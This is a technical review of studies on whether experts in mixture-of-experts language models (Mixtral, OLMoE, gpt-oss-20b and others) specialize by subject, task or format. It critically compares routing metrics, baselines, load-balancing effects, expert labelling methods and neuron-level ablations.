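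Arbitrary categories are a fair baseline for a claim of specialization only if they share the confound of the real categories. Suppose a probe separates medical from legal text with 97% accuracy, and the text comes from four medical and four legal websites. With shuffled labels, the probe would score about 50%, and the subject would seem to explain the difference. But there are 18 ways to divide the eight websites into two groups that each contain two medical and two legal sites. These groups don't differ in subject, but a probe can still learn to separate them by recognizing the websites. If it scores 95% on them, recognizing websites could explain nearly all of its success on the real categories. The analyst could then test the original probe on medical and legal websites that were not in its training data, where remembering particular sites would not help.

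## Do experts in language models specialize by subject?

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router explicitly chooses experts for every token, so an analyst can easily count which experts receive medical text and which receive code. Some researchers who have done this report experts for particular domains, while others report that the same few experts handle everything.

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they counted. Some experts are used much more often for certain broad kinds of text, such as computer code or scientific papers. But these kinds of text differ in vocabulary and layout as well as subject, and there is only weak evidence that any expert specializes in a subject such as medicine or law.

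### Mixtral and OLMoE

The best-known negative result concerns Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two for each token. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran parts of the Pile through the model and measured the share of routing that went to each expert in the first, middle and last layers. The shares were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of computer-generated maths problems differed slightly, probably because its language is artificial and narrow.

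The routing wasn't random, though. The word "self" in Python code and the word "Question" in English text each often went to the same expert. In the middle layer, neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert 24–28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Routing depended on something in the text, but apparently not on its topic.

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, reported the opposite for their own model, OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses 8 of 64 experts per layer. They defined two scores:

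domain specialization(E, D) = N(E, D) / N(D)

vocabulary specialization(E, x) = N(E, x) / N(x)

N(D) is the number of tokens from domain D, and N(E, D) is how many of them the router sends to expert E. The second formula is the same calculation for a single vocabulary item x, such as the word "brother". The baseline for the first score is 8/64, or 12.5%. One expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv papers, and many others were far above or below the baseline for a particular source. On C4, a general collection of web pages, the router used the experts much more evenly.

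The vocabulary score mostly counted only the expert with the highest weight, which lowers the baseline to 1.6%. In layer 7, one expert was the first choice for 91% of occurrences of "brother" and 70% of occurrences of "wife". Another was the first choice for 98% of occurrences of "Jesus" and 80% of occurrences of "Quran". In later layers, the choice of expert depended more on the word the model was predicting than on the word it had just read.

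Muennighoff and colleagues point out that the two scores are linked. The expert for family words is among the three most active experts in its layer on books, and books contain far more family words than scientific papers do. An analyst who saw only the domain score might call it an expert for fiction, when it may respond to "mother" and "husband" wherever they occur.

They also applied the domain score to Mixtral and found that its experts stayed close to the 25% baseline for every source. The baseline is 25% because each token goes to two of eight experts. Jiang and colleagues' figure is 12.5% because it is a share of all assignments, and each token has two. The two papers are therefore consistent about Mixtral, and the two models differ even when measured with the same score and categories.

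Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that OLMoE's experts have little redundant knowledge, but routing preferences don't establish that. Engmann and colleagues removed most of a token's experts in OLMoE's earlier layers with little effect, which suggests more redundancy.

### A few strong preferences among many weak ones

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile. In an early, a middle and a late layer, they calculated each expert's routing preference for each subset, which is equivalent to OLMoE's domain score divided by the expert's share of all tokens. If an expert receives 12.5% of all tokens, a domain score of 12.5% gives a preference of 1, and a score of 100% gives the maximum preference of 8.

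Most preferences were close to 1 or lower. Lasy and colleagues plotted a random selection of experts, some of which had strong spikes for subsets such as GitHub or arXiv, but they argue that the distribution over all pairs of experts and subsets matters more. If each subset had its own dedicated experts, they would expect most preferences to be near 0 and a few to be very high.

That prediction assumes that the dedicated experts take nearly all of a subset's routing. A weaker kind of specialization would be hard to see in the distribution. Suppose that the 16 subsets are equally common, that all 32 experts are equally busy, and that each subset has one expert of its own, which receives half of the subset's tokens. If the remaining routing is as even as possible, the 512 pairs look like this:

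| Pairs | Number | Routing preference |
|---|---|---|
| A subset and its own expert | 16 | 4 |
| That expert and the other 15 subsets | 240 | 0.8 |
| The 16 experts without a subset | 256 | 1 |

About 97% of the pairs are at 0.8 or 1, although every subset has an expert that strongly prefers it. The distribution for gpt-oss-20b is good evidence that a typical expert doesn't specialize in one Pile subset, but weak evidence that no such specialists exist. Muennighoff and colleagues emphasized the extreme values and Lasy and colleagues the typical ones, so both findings could easily be true of the same model.

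Lasy and colleagues also acknowledge that the relevant domains could cut across the Pile's subsets. Most subsets are defined by where the text came from rather than by its subject. A Wikipedia article about contract law and a court ruling on a contract have the same subject but belong to different subsets. An expert might also perform a task that isn't tied to any subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives the example of closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language of many scientific papers, and notes that such an expert may receive tokens from any field.

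### The same experts for every exam subject

Exam questions seem better suited to testing specialization by subject because they come with subject labels. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights at the last token of each question and listed the experts with the highest averages, taking as many as the model uses per token.

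The lists were nearly the same for every domain. The overlap between two lists (the number of experts on both divided by the number on either) averaged 0.87 in all three models. OLMoE's lists have eight experts each, and two domains typically share seven or eight of them, while two random lists would share one. Wang, Xu and colleagues call the most consistently high-ranked experts a "standing committee". In the layers they describe in detail, the committee has two to five experts and receives up to 70.5% of the routing weight.

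This result may depend more on measuring routing at the last token of an exam question than on the question's subject. At that token the model is about to produce an answer, whatever the subject. Routing weights in OLMoE were also extremely unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.90 (0 means all experts have equal weight, and values near 1 mean a few have nearly all of it), whereas Muennighoff and colleagues found that the same model used its experts fairly evenly on web pages. The committee could therefore consist largely of experts for answering multiple-choice questions. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues also analyzed web text and found that common words such as "the" go to committee members across domains, so token position is unlikely to explain the whole result.

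The overlap score also doesn't measure differences in weight. Two domains can share all eight top experts and still use them in very different proportions. The method includes a domain only if its routing patterns form a cluster sufficiently distinct from the other domains. Routing in these domains therefore carries information about the subject, even though the top experts are mostly the same.

To test whether the committee matters, Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed its members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this reduced accuracy from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3%, and raised the share of questions with no answer from 3% to at least 36%. On the questions it did answer, the altered model was right less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Suppressing the committee probably disrupted the model's ability to give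 an answer at all, so the drop doesn't show that these experts hold knowledge shared by all subjects. Wang, Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not systematically compare these results with the effect of suppressing random experts.

### Looking for domain experts by changing their weights

Two other studies from 2026 report that domain experts exist. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, studied Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE on three "domains": emotions in television dialogue, MMLU and school maths problems. These are really three tasks, and MMLU alone covers many subjects. They scored each expert by

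S = (1 − H) × A

where A is how often the router picks the expert in a domain, and H measures how uncertain the router is about it. Separately, they looked for "driver experts", whose routing scores have a large effect on the model's output when slightly changed.

Only a minority of experts showed a strong domain preference. Hu and colleagues found the strongest specialization in Mixtral, the model in which the two earlier papers had found the least. They may have misread the score, because they define a specialist as an expert with a high score but cite Mixtral's unusually low-scoring experts as evidence of specialization. Even a high score wouldn't prove that an expert specializes, because an expert that the router picks often and confidently in all three domains would score highly in each.

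Raising the weights of the domain experts improved DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy on emotions from 60.8% to 62.4%, and lowering them reduced Mixtral's from 51.4% to 43.1%. These changes in accuracy show that the domain experts contribute to the task. To show that they specialize in it, one would also need to change the weights of other experts by the same amount and test the domain experts on other tasks.

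The same problem affects the evidence in Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, which covers ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. They first estimated how much each token in a set of maths questions affects the model's loss, and labelled the most influential tokens "domain-specific" and the rest "common". They then scored each expert by

g(e) = P(e | D) × [P(specific | e) − P(common | e)]

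An expert's score is how often the router uses it on maths, multiplied by the difference between the two kinds of token as shares of the expert's tokens. Tripling the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert improved accuracy on maths questions in all ten models, by 3% to 45%. Do and colleagues take this as evidence that every model has at least one expert for mathematics.

But the score doesn't compare maths with any other subject, so an expert that handles the important words in every subject could score highest for maths. Do and colleagues recommend labelling between 15% and 50% of tokens as domain-specific, so for a typical expert the difference in brackets is negative. If it is negative for every expert, the highest score tends to go to one that the router hardly uses. Do and colleagues also report that boosting the experts for a target domain generalizes well to other domains,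 which one would not expect if those experts served only the target.

The six studies use very different measures:

| Study | Models | Categories | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Mixtral | Pile subsets | Expert's share of a subset's routing | 12.5% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | OLMoE, Mixtral | Text sources, single words | Share of a category's tokens that the expert receives | 12.5% for OLMoE's domains, 25% for Mixtral's |
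| Lasy and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 16 Pile subsets | Routing preference | 1 |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | OLMoE and two others | Nine groups of exam subjects | Overlap of the top experts | About 0.07 by chance for OLMoE |
| Hu and colleagues | Mixtral and two others | Three tasks | Frequency and certainty of use, effect of new weights | Unchanged model |
| Do and colleagues | Ten models | Maths questions | Accuracy after boosting one expert | Unchanged model |

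### Routing follows the model's geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why experts come to prefer some kinds of text at all. If h is a token's hidden state (the activations that reach the router) and P is the router's matrix of weights, the experts' scores are P h. Because this is a linear operation, two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. The paper makes this precise with a bound:

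‖P hᵢ − P hⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P Π‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The left side is the distance between the router scores of tokens i and j. Π keeps only the few directions along which hidden states vary most, and I − Π keeps the rest. The first term on the right is the router's greatest sensitivity to these main directions, multiplied by how far apart the tokens are along them. The second term is a remainder, which is small if the main directions account for most of the variation. For example, if the sensitivity is 2, the tokens are 0.1 apart along the main directions and the remainder is 0.01, the distance between their scores is at most 0.21.

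The bound doesn't rule out similar scores for tokens with very different hidden states, because the router's scores may not depend on the directions in which those states differ. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick observed such tokens in five models, which undercuts their statement that similar hidden states are "necessary and sufficient" to explain similar routing. Similar scores don't quite guarantee the same experts either, because when two experts are nearly tied for the last slot, a tiny difference in scores decides which one the router picks.

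The pattern also holds for whole passages. In a comparison of 100 passages of general web text with 100 from mathematical web pages, passages with more similar hidden states used more similar experts, and passages from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states. This is a plausible explanation for the preferences in OLMoE. BERT's text collections also occupied separate regions of its activation space, so a router using those activations could have sent them to different experts without representing their subjects. A router can send arXiv papers to a particular expert more often than other text whenever their hidden states differ, whether the difference comes from physics, LaTeX or long sentences.

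Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call specialization a property of the model's representations and not of its routing. This slightly overstates the case, since training shapes both together and the router's weights determine which differences between hidden states affect the choice of expert. Still, their account means that explaining why an expert receives certain text requires working out what the hidden states encode.

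### Solutions to the same maths problem

In one experiment, they tested whether routing follows the content of a problem. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and compared which experts the solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing. These sets overlapped by only about 60% for two solutions to the same problem written by different models. This was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems, and well below the overlap between one model's repeated attempts at the same problem.

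An author's way of writing affects routing about as much as the problem does. The experiment can't show whether the models have experts for mathematics, because every solution is mathematical. Solutions to law or biology questions would provide a comparison.

It's also hard to judge whether 60% is a lot, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how many experts each set contains. If each set contained half of the experts, two random sets would overlap by 33% on average. If each contained three quarters of them, random sets would overlap by 60%. The comparisons between solutions are still informative.

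### Short prompts and long answers

The length and position of the text can also change the result. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick note that earlier studies used short inputs, with fewer than 100 tokens for MMLU questions. They found that when gpt-oss-20b read a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon, its later layers used almost identical experts for both. As the model wrote its answer to the question, the experts it used diverged from those for the Wimbledon passage.

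They also kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing the 12 that were used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but it rose substantially when the text included the model's answers. An analyst who looked only at prompts would conclude that the other 20 experts hardly matter.

They suspect that gpt-oss-20b's fixed answer format is the cause. Its answers begin similarly whatever the prompt, so the last layers may be preparing the same opening words. Removing the chat formatting made the experts less alike, and a model that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering showed no comparable effect. The standing committee may have a similar cause, since Wang, Xu and colleagues measured routing just before the answer.

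### Upcycling and load balancing

Differences in categories and inputs can't explain why OLMoE and Mixtral get different results on the same measure of specialization. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mistral AI made Mixtral by upcycling, or creating the experts by copying part of an ordinary trained model several times, then training further. Experts that start out identical may never become very different. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the models also differ in their training data and in the number and size of their experts.

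Small models trained from scratch, with eight experts per layer and a standard router, also spread most kinds of text almost evenly, so upcycling isn't necessary for even routing. Models of the same size developed clear preferences when they used a router that lets the number of experts vary from token to token. In one middle layer, a single expert received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. All three contain a lot of code or LaTeX, so this expert may have specialized in a format rather than a subject.

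Load balancing, the training penalty for uneven use of experts, probably matters more. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick analyse a simple case in which each hidden state is h = μ + ξ, where μ is the same for every token in a batch and ξ varies between tokens and averages to zero. The penalty is the squared distance between the experts' average weights and equal weights. When router scores are small, an expert's weight depends almost linearly on its score, so the ξ terms cancel in the average and only the effect of μ remains. The penalty can then be close to zero only if μ adds nearly the same amount to every expert's score, which means μ has almost no influence on which experts the router picks.

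If a batch contains only medical text, whatever the medical tokens have in common is part of μ, and the penalty trains the router to ignore it. If the batch covers many subjects, those common features distinguish medical tokens from the rest, so the router can use them. Lasy and colleagues argue similarly, without the algebra, that because a single document is mostly about one subject, balancing over a few documents forces tokens on that subject to spread across all the experts.

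Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *MoE Routing Testbed* by training small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, nearly all with different scripts. The models had 32 experts and used four per token, so each language could have four experts of its own. To measure specialization, they took the share of each expert's tokens that came from its most common language and averaged these shares across experts. They left out tokens that don't clearly belong to one language. When they balanced the load over one sequence at a time, more even use of experts meant less specialization. Balancing over up to 64 sequences allowed much more of both. The choice of balancing method made little difference, and the main findings held in a model 35 times larger.

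Some published models may therefore lack specialized experts because of how their developers' software grouped the training text. According to Falke and colleagues, many public training frameworks by default balance only over the text on one device, which is often a single sequence. However, languages with their own scripts are about the easiest categories to separate, and only Arabic had a clean result in the ablations of Command A+. Balancing over more text might do much less to separate medicine from law, which share most of their vocabulary.

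Evenly distributed routing can also hide differences between experts. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combined models for maths, code and Wikipedia text with a general model, making each an expert in a single network. On a programming test with load balancing, the router gave the code expert only a slightly higher probability than the others. Without load balancing, the code expert's probability fell to zero. An analyst could not have told from the routing alone that one expert had started out as a programming model.

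### Assigning experts by domain

Developers can also make specialization a goal of training, as *EMO* (2026) does by pursuing modularity during pretraining. Falke and colleagues measured what a model gains when its designers assign experts to domains. They built a reference router that sends tokens typical of one language only to that language's four experts and lets the model learn where to send the rest. They decided which tokens were typical using the confidence of a classifier trained to guess the language from a token.

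The model predicted text better when about half of the tokens were assigned by language than it did with any of the fully learned routers tested. Specialization by domain can therefore improve a model even when ordinary training doesn't produce it. But assigning every token by language gave the worst results. Digits, punctuation and many names appear in all eight languages, and the model did better when it could assign these tokens another way.

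## The same experts described with finer categories

Subject labels such as "medicine" describe few experts well, but the labels may be the problem. An expert could specialize in something narrower than a subject, a task that comes up in many subjects, or several unrelated narrow things. Three studies from 2026 explored these possibilities, using some of the same models, and reached different conclusions about what an expert is.

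### Experts for small tasks

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Jeremy Herbst, Stefan Wermter and Jae Hee Lee argue that experts mostly carry out small, specific tasks. Their best example is the LaTeX bracket expert from the previous section, in OLMoE's last layer. It receives variables, commands and punctuation from mathematical notation and makes closing braces more likely as the next token. An analyst who sorted its tokens only by subject might call it a mathematics expert.

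They labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

1. They ran about 62,500 passages of 32 tokens through the model. For each token, they multiplied the length of the expert's output vector by the router's weight, which gives the size of the expert's contribution.
2. For each expert, they ranked the passages by their largest contribution and kept the top 40.
3. Gemini read 20 of these, along with the tokens that the expert promoted most, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words.
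4. Gemini then judged whether the label fitted 10 more passages from the top 40 and 10 passages chosen for other experts in the same layer.

Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. But the label and its test both come from the 40 strongest passages out of 62,500, and looking only at top examples made BERT's neuron 221 seem to stand for song titles. The labels also don't all describe tasks. Other experts have labels for patent and legal documents, Iranian administrative geography and the rules of role-playing games, which are subjects, though mostly narrow ones.

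### Broad and narrow specialization

Herbst and colleagues therefore also measured specialization without labels. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of tokens that the model represents similarly, using 10, 50, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 clusters. They then compared each expert's share of tokens from each cluster with the average for its layer. Their score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the expert and the layer have no clusters in common. They calculated it once for the tokens an expert receives and once for the tokens it promotes. These are the results for three experts:

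| Expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

In OLMoE's late layers, experts' scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that these experts specialize in tasks rather than broad subjects.

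Some increase was almost inevitable. Splitting categories can't lower this divergence, for the same reason that merging them can't raise mutual information. But small decreases are possible here, because the 5,000 clusters aren't exact subdivisions of the 10 and the score includes a correction for sampling noise. The size of the increase is more informative. If medicine were one of the ten clusters, an expert that promoted all medical words in their usual proportions would score the same at both levels, so a large increase shows that an expert favours a narrow group of tokens.

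The measure can distinguish narrow specialization from broad, but not tasks from subjects. With the finer categories, the role-playing expert's score rises about as much as the bracket expert's, even though role-playing games are a subject. The rise in the bracket expert's score therefore doesn't show that the expert performs a task.

To test whether the labels predict what experts do on new text, Herbst and colleagues took ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers. Given only an expert's label, Gemini wrote 20 short texts, each with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. On texts written for other experts, the router left it inactive 80% of the time.

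Both results need to be compared with a baseline. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so any expert the router picks is among the eight contributors. The router leaves out an average expert 87.5% of the time, so a rate of 80% is not evidence of selectivity. The evidence for the labels is that the router usually picked the expert on the matching texts, whereas it would pick an expert 12.5% of the time by chance.

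### Experts for unrelated micro-domains

Lasy and colleagues start from a simple count. Text contains far more micro-domains than a layer has experts, so some experts must serve several. They set out two hypotheses about which micro-domains share an expert:

- **Domain specialization:** similar micro-domains share an expert. One expert might serve anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, and "medicine" would describe it well.
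- **Superposed specialization:** unrelated micro-domains share an expert, so only a list can describe it.

The second name comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting several features use the same neurons. Lasy and colleagues favour this hypothesis. For example, the features that best predict the use of one randomly chosen expert from gpt-oss-20b include words for injuries such as "bruised", code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

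Their main argument for expecting such mixtures is that sharing neurons causes errors when two features are active together. Bruises and diodes rarely appear in the same text, so an expert can process both with the same neurons and make few errors. Anatomy and surgery often appear together, so sharing neurons between them would cause more errors. This argument leaves out a possible benefit of grouping similar material, since an expert could reuse what it has learned about anatomy when it processes surgery. We can't determine from theory alone which effect is larger.

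Their other argument is the one from the previous section, that load balancing over a few documents spreads each subject across all the experts. It's unclear whether this applies to the models in the study. OLMoE's training batches contained 4 million tokens, enough to cover many subjects, so the argument applies to OLMoE only if its load balancing covered much smaller portions of text. OpenAI hasn't reported the batch size for gpt-oss-20b.

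### Counting the clusters

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for micro-domains, which takes for granted that the features are reliable. They first looked for the features that lead the router to pick a given expert. An expert's margin is its router score minus the score it must beat to be picked. For each token, they estimated how much the margin would fall if a feature were missing, by multiplying the feature's activation by the slope of the margin along the feature's direction. The feature's score for the expert is then

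S = (mean of c over tokens sent to the expert) − (mean of c over all other tokens)

where c is the estimated fall, or zero if the estimate is negative.

Lasy and colleagues kept each expert's 20 highest-scoring features. A language model described every feature in words, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They reasoned that an expert with one domain should have all 20 features in one cluster, while an expert with 20 unrelated micro-domains should have them in 20 clusters. On average, an expert's features occupied 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer. Random features would occupy about 16.6.

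The chance value depends on the number of clusters. If K clusters are equally large, 20 random features occupy an average of

K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)²⁰)

clusters. The count for a perfectly coherent expert depends on K too. Suppose 32 experts, as in gpt-oss-20b, divide the clusters equally and each takes a group of similar ones:

| Clusters in total | Occupied by 20 random features | Occupied by 20 features of a coherent expert |
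|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 1 |
| 50 | 16.6 | 1 or 2 |
| 500 | 19.6 | about 11.5 |

A count of 11.3 is impossible with 10 clusters, but with 500 clusters it would be normal for a coherent expert, so it isn't the number of things an expert does. Lasy and colleagues chose 50 clusters using a standard measure of how well separated the clusters are, which doesn't show whether a cluster is as broad as a domain.

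We can still conclude that a typical expert's features don't belong to one broad domain. With 50 clusters, they occupy 11.3, far more than the 1 or 2 that a coherent expert's features would occupy. Broader clusters would probably not change this. Merging the 50 clusters into ten groups of five would still leave 11 occupied clusters spread across at least three groups.

Lasy and colleagues also conclude that experts have *some* thematic coherence, because 11.3 is below the chance value of 16.6. This conclusion is less secure because the chance value assumes equally large clusters. If five of the 50 clusters contained two thirds of the features, random features would occupy only about 11 clusters. Shuffling the selected features among the experts and counting the clusters again would give a better baseline.

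Two other choices could have raised the count. First, Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to at most one expert. The router in gpt-oss-20b picks four experts per token, so a feature for diseases might help select all four. Under this rule, only one of them is assigned that feature, and the others are assigned lower-scoring features that may have nothing to do with medicine. Counting again without the rule would show how much it affects the result.

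The other choice is to compare features by the meaning of their descriptions. "Closing brackets in Python" and "closing brackets in LaTeX" might fall into different clusters, one for programming and one for mathematics, although an expert could treat them as the same task. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts may group tokens that need similar processing, but leave the question to future work.

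The two accounts can be hard to tell apart, as an expert in OLMoE's layer 11 shows. Gemini labelled it as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of the expert's 20 examples contained "i.e.". The expert also helps to complete "jungle" after "j", "Answers" after "An", and file paths after "C". Its role could be described as a union of unrelated micro-domains, or as the single task of continuing something from its first letter or two. Deciding between these descriptions would require examining what the expert computes for each kind of input, as well as which inputs it receives.

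### Why the explanation scores differ

Lasy and colleagues' RouterInterp method turns an expert's top 45 features into a written explanation. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and the router picks the expert, and others in which the feature is active but the router doesn't pick it. A second model then uses the explanation to judge which new passages the expert helps to process. In a small check, the second model agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

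Lasy and colleagues also tested the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues in the same way. These are the mean F1 scores:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The same labelling method scored above 0.8 for most experts in its authors' own test. Much of the difference comes from the proportion of positive examples. The formula is

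F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Herbst and colleagues used 10 positive and 10 negative examples, so always answering yes would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative examples because an average expert in these models receives 12.5% of tokens. With that split, always answering yes scores 0.26.

Suppose a label leads the judge to accept 80% of positive examples and 20% of negative ones. With 10 of each, the judge gets 8 hits, 2 false alarms and 2 misses, and F1 is 0.80. With 15 positive and 85 negative examples, it gets 12 hits, 17 false alarms and 3 misses, and F1 drops to 0.55 even though the label is equally good.

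The rest of the gap probably comes from harder examples and a stricter judge. Herbst and colleagues took their positive examples from each expert's 40 strongest passages, while Lasy and colleagues accepted any passage with a token that the router sent to the expert. Lasy and colleagues also told the judge to reject passages that merely contained a word from the explanation. Under these conditions, 19% of OLMoE's experts had labels so narrow that they scored exactly zero. The two results are compatible because a short label can describe an expert's strongest contributions well without predicting well where the router sends ordinary text.

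RouterInterp's higher score is only weak evidence for superposed specialization. Its explanations can list many patterns, while Herbst and colleagues asked for at most 12 words. It is fairer to compare RouterInterp's explanations with those a language model wrote from an expert's passages, without features and under similar length instructions. These scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. A detailed list could also improve predictions for an expert with one broad domain. For example, an expert in medicine could be described more precisely by listing anatomy, diseases and procedures.

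Lasy and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the router's choices in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b directly from features. The classifiers' F1 score was 0.73 with all 128 of a token's active features but 0.27 with only 8. They interpret the drop as a sign that experts have several unrelated roles. But a single medical sentence activates many features, so predicting even a purely medical expert might require many of them.

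### Neurons in place of experts

Analysts can also study units other than the single expert. In *Specialization through Collaboration*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study groups of experts across layers and match them to functions such as mathematical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues study the individual neurons inside experts, and their work on six mixture-of-experts models showed how the choice of unit affects a finding.

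Herbst and colleagues had also searched for the single neuron that best identified each of 58 concepts, such as adverbs or the numerators of fractions. They found better ones in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary models of similar active size, but their comparison favours experts in two ways. They took the best result from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but from only 16 layers in the ordinary model OLMo-1B. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. If 90% of those tokens have the concept, labelling every token as having it gives an F1 of 0.95.

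Even if the neurons really are more specific, the expert as a whole may not be coherent. One of its neurons could respond only to adverbs and another only to fractions.

Zhou and colleagues score neuron i by the total size of its contribution to the layer's output:

Iᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ × √( Σ [p(t) × aᵢ(t)]² )

Here aᵢ(t) is the neuron's activation on token t, p(t) is the router's weight for the neuron's expert (zero if the router didn't pick that expert), and ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the neuron's vector of output weights. The sum covers every token in a sample of text. A neuron can therefore score highly because it responds strongly or because the router sends its expert many tokens.

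They ranked each layer's neurons separately for nine kinds of text. As the first section described, samples of the same kind shared far more of their top 6.25% of neurons than samples of different kinds did. The contrast was similar for the top 1%, where samples shared 51–68% within a kind and 8–13% across kinds.

Two samples could share neurons simply because the router sends both to the same experts. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fixed how many neurons came from each expert and calculated the overlap expected if the choice within each expert were random. For the top 6.25%, the real overlap was 22–40 percentage points higher. The samples therefore share more neurons than their shared experts would explain, which a count of tokens per expert can't show.

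### Task format as a rival category

The nine kinds of text combine five types of content (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code) with two formats. Every type except code comes both as multiple-choice questions and as text for generation, such as worked solutions or conversations, so the effects of content and format can be compared. The table averages the published overlaps over six models and four cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 12.5% of neurons. The 13% was calculated from the other averages and the overall average for different kinds of text.

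| | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Same content | 61% (generation), 67% (multiple choice) | 35% |
| Different content | 15% (generation), 21% (multiple choice) | 13% |

Content matters more than format. Two samples that have only their content in common share 35% of their neurons, while two that have only their format in common share 15–21%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. But changing the format of medical text still replaces a large part of its "medical" neurons.

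The 61% and 67% overlaps may also reflect a third category, the source of the text, because both samples of a given kind come from the same datasets. For code, these are two closely related collections of programming exercises. Taking one sample from each dataset would show how much of the overlap remains when the source changes. The content types are also uneven, since the multiple-choice mathematics includes general science questions and "Chinese" is a language rather than a subject.

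Ablation confirms that format matters. Zhou and colleagues switched off the top 10% of neurons for one kind of text at a time. Qwen3.5 normally scores 84% on C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese. It scored 77% without the neurons for Chinese generation text and 37% without those for Chinese multiple-choice questions. In three other models, switching off either set of neurons reduced the score to roughly the 25% expected from guessing.

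With their top neurons for code removed, all six models solved at most 0.4% of the programming problems in two tests. Removing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points on any task. The models clearly need these neurons for code, but the neurons may not specialize in it. Each set includes neurons that also rank highly for other kinds of text, and Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the neurons removed. Testing a model without its code neurons on medical questions would show whether the damage is specific to code.

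A score alone can also be misleading. Removing the neurons for medical multiple-choice questions raised Qwen1.5's accuracy on a medical test from 15% to 46%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions. Without those neurons, it mostly answered "yes" or "no", which are more often correct.

### How mixed experts can prefer a domain

Zhou and colleagues use their neuron scores to explain why some studies find experts for particular domains and others don't. They first looked at neurons that rank in the top 6.25% for exactly one of the nine kinds of text. For each expert, they then calculated

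enrichment = (a kind's share of these neurons in the expert) / (its share of these neurons in the whole layer)

This is the same ratio as a routing preference, but with neurons instead of tokens. On average, only 13–23% of experts were clearly enriched for a given kind of text, but those experts contained 66–83% of the neurons exclusive to it. Most experts also contained neurons for several kinds of text.

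The router tends to send each kind of text to the experts that are enriched for it. In Qwen3, these experts received 40% of the routing for their own kind and an average of 14% for the others. In Qwen1.5, the gap was much smaller, at 27% against 23%. An expert can therefore prefer medical text and still process a lot of code. Researchers who look for preferences will find them, but most experts handle a mixture of domains rather than a single clear one.

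This account is plausible, but the link between neurons and routing is partly built into the score. An expert that receives more medical tokens accumulates larger medical contributions, so more of its neurons will rank highly for medicine. Zhou and colleagues checked this by dividing each score by the square root of the number of tokens the expert received. The typical correlation between enrichment and routing preference fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, depending on the model, so the link persists but is much weaker. Neurons still overlapped far more within a kind of text (49–64%) than across kinds (16–27%).

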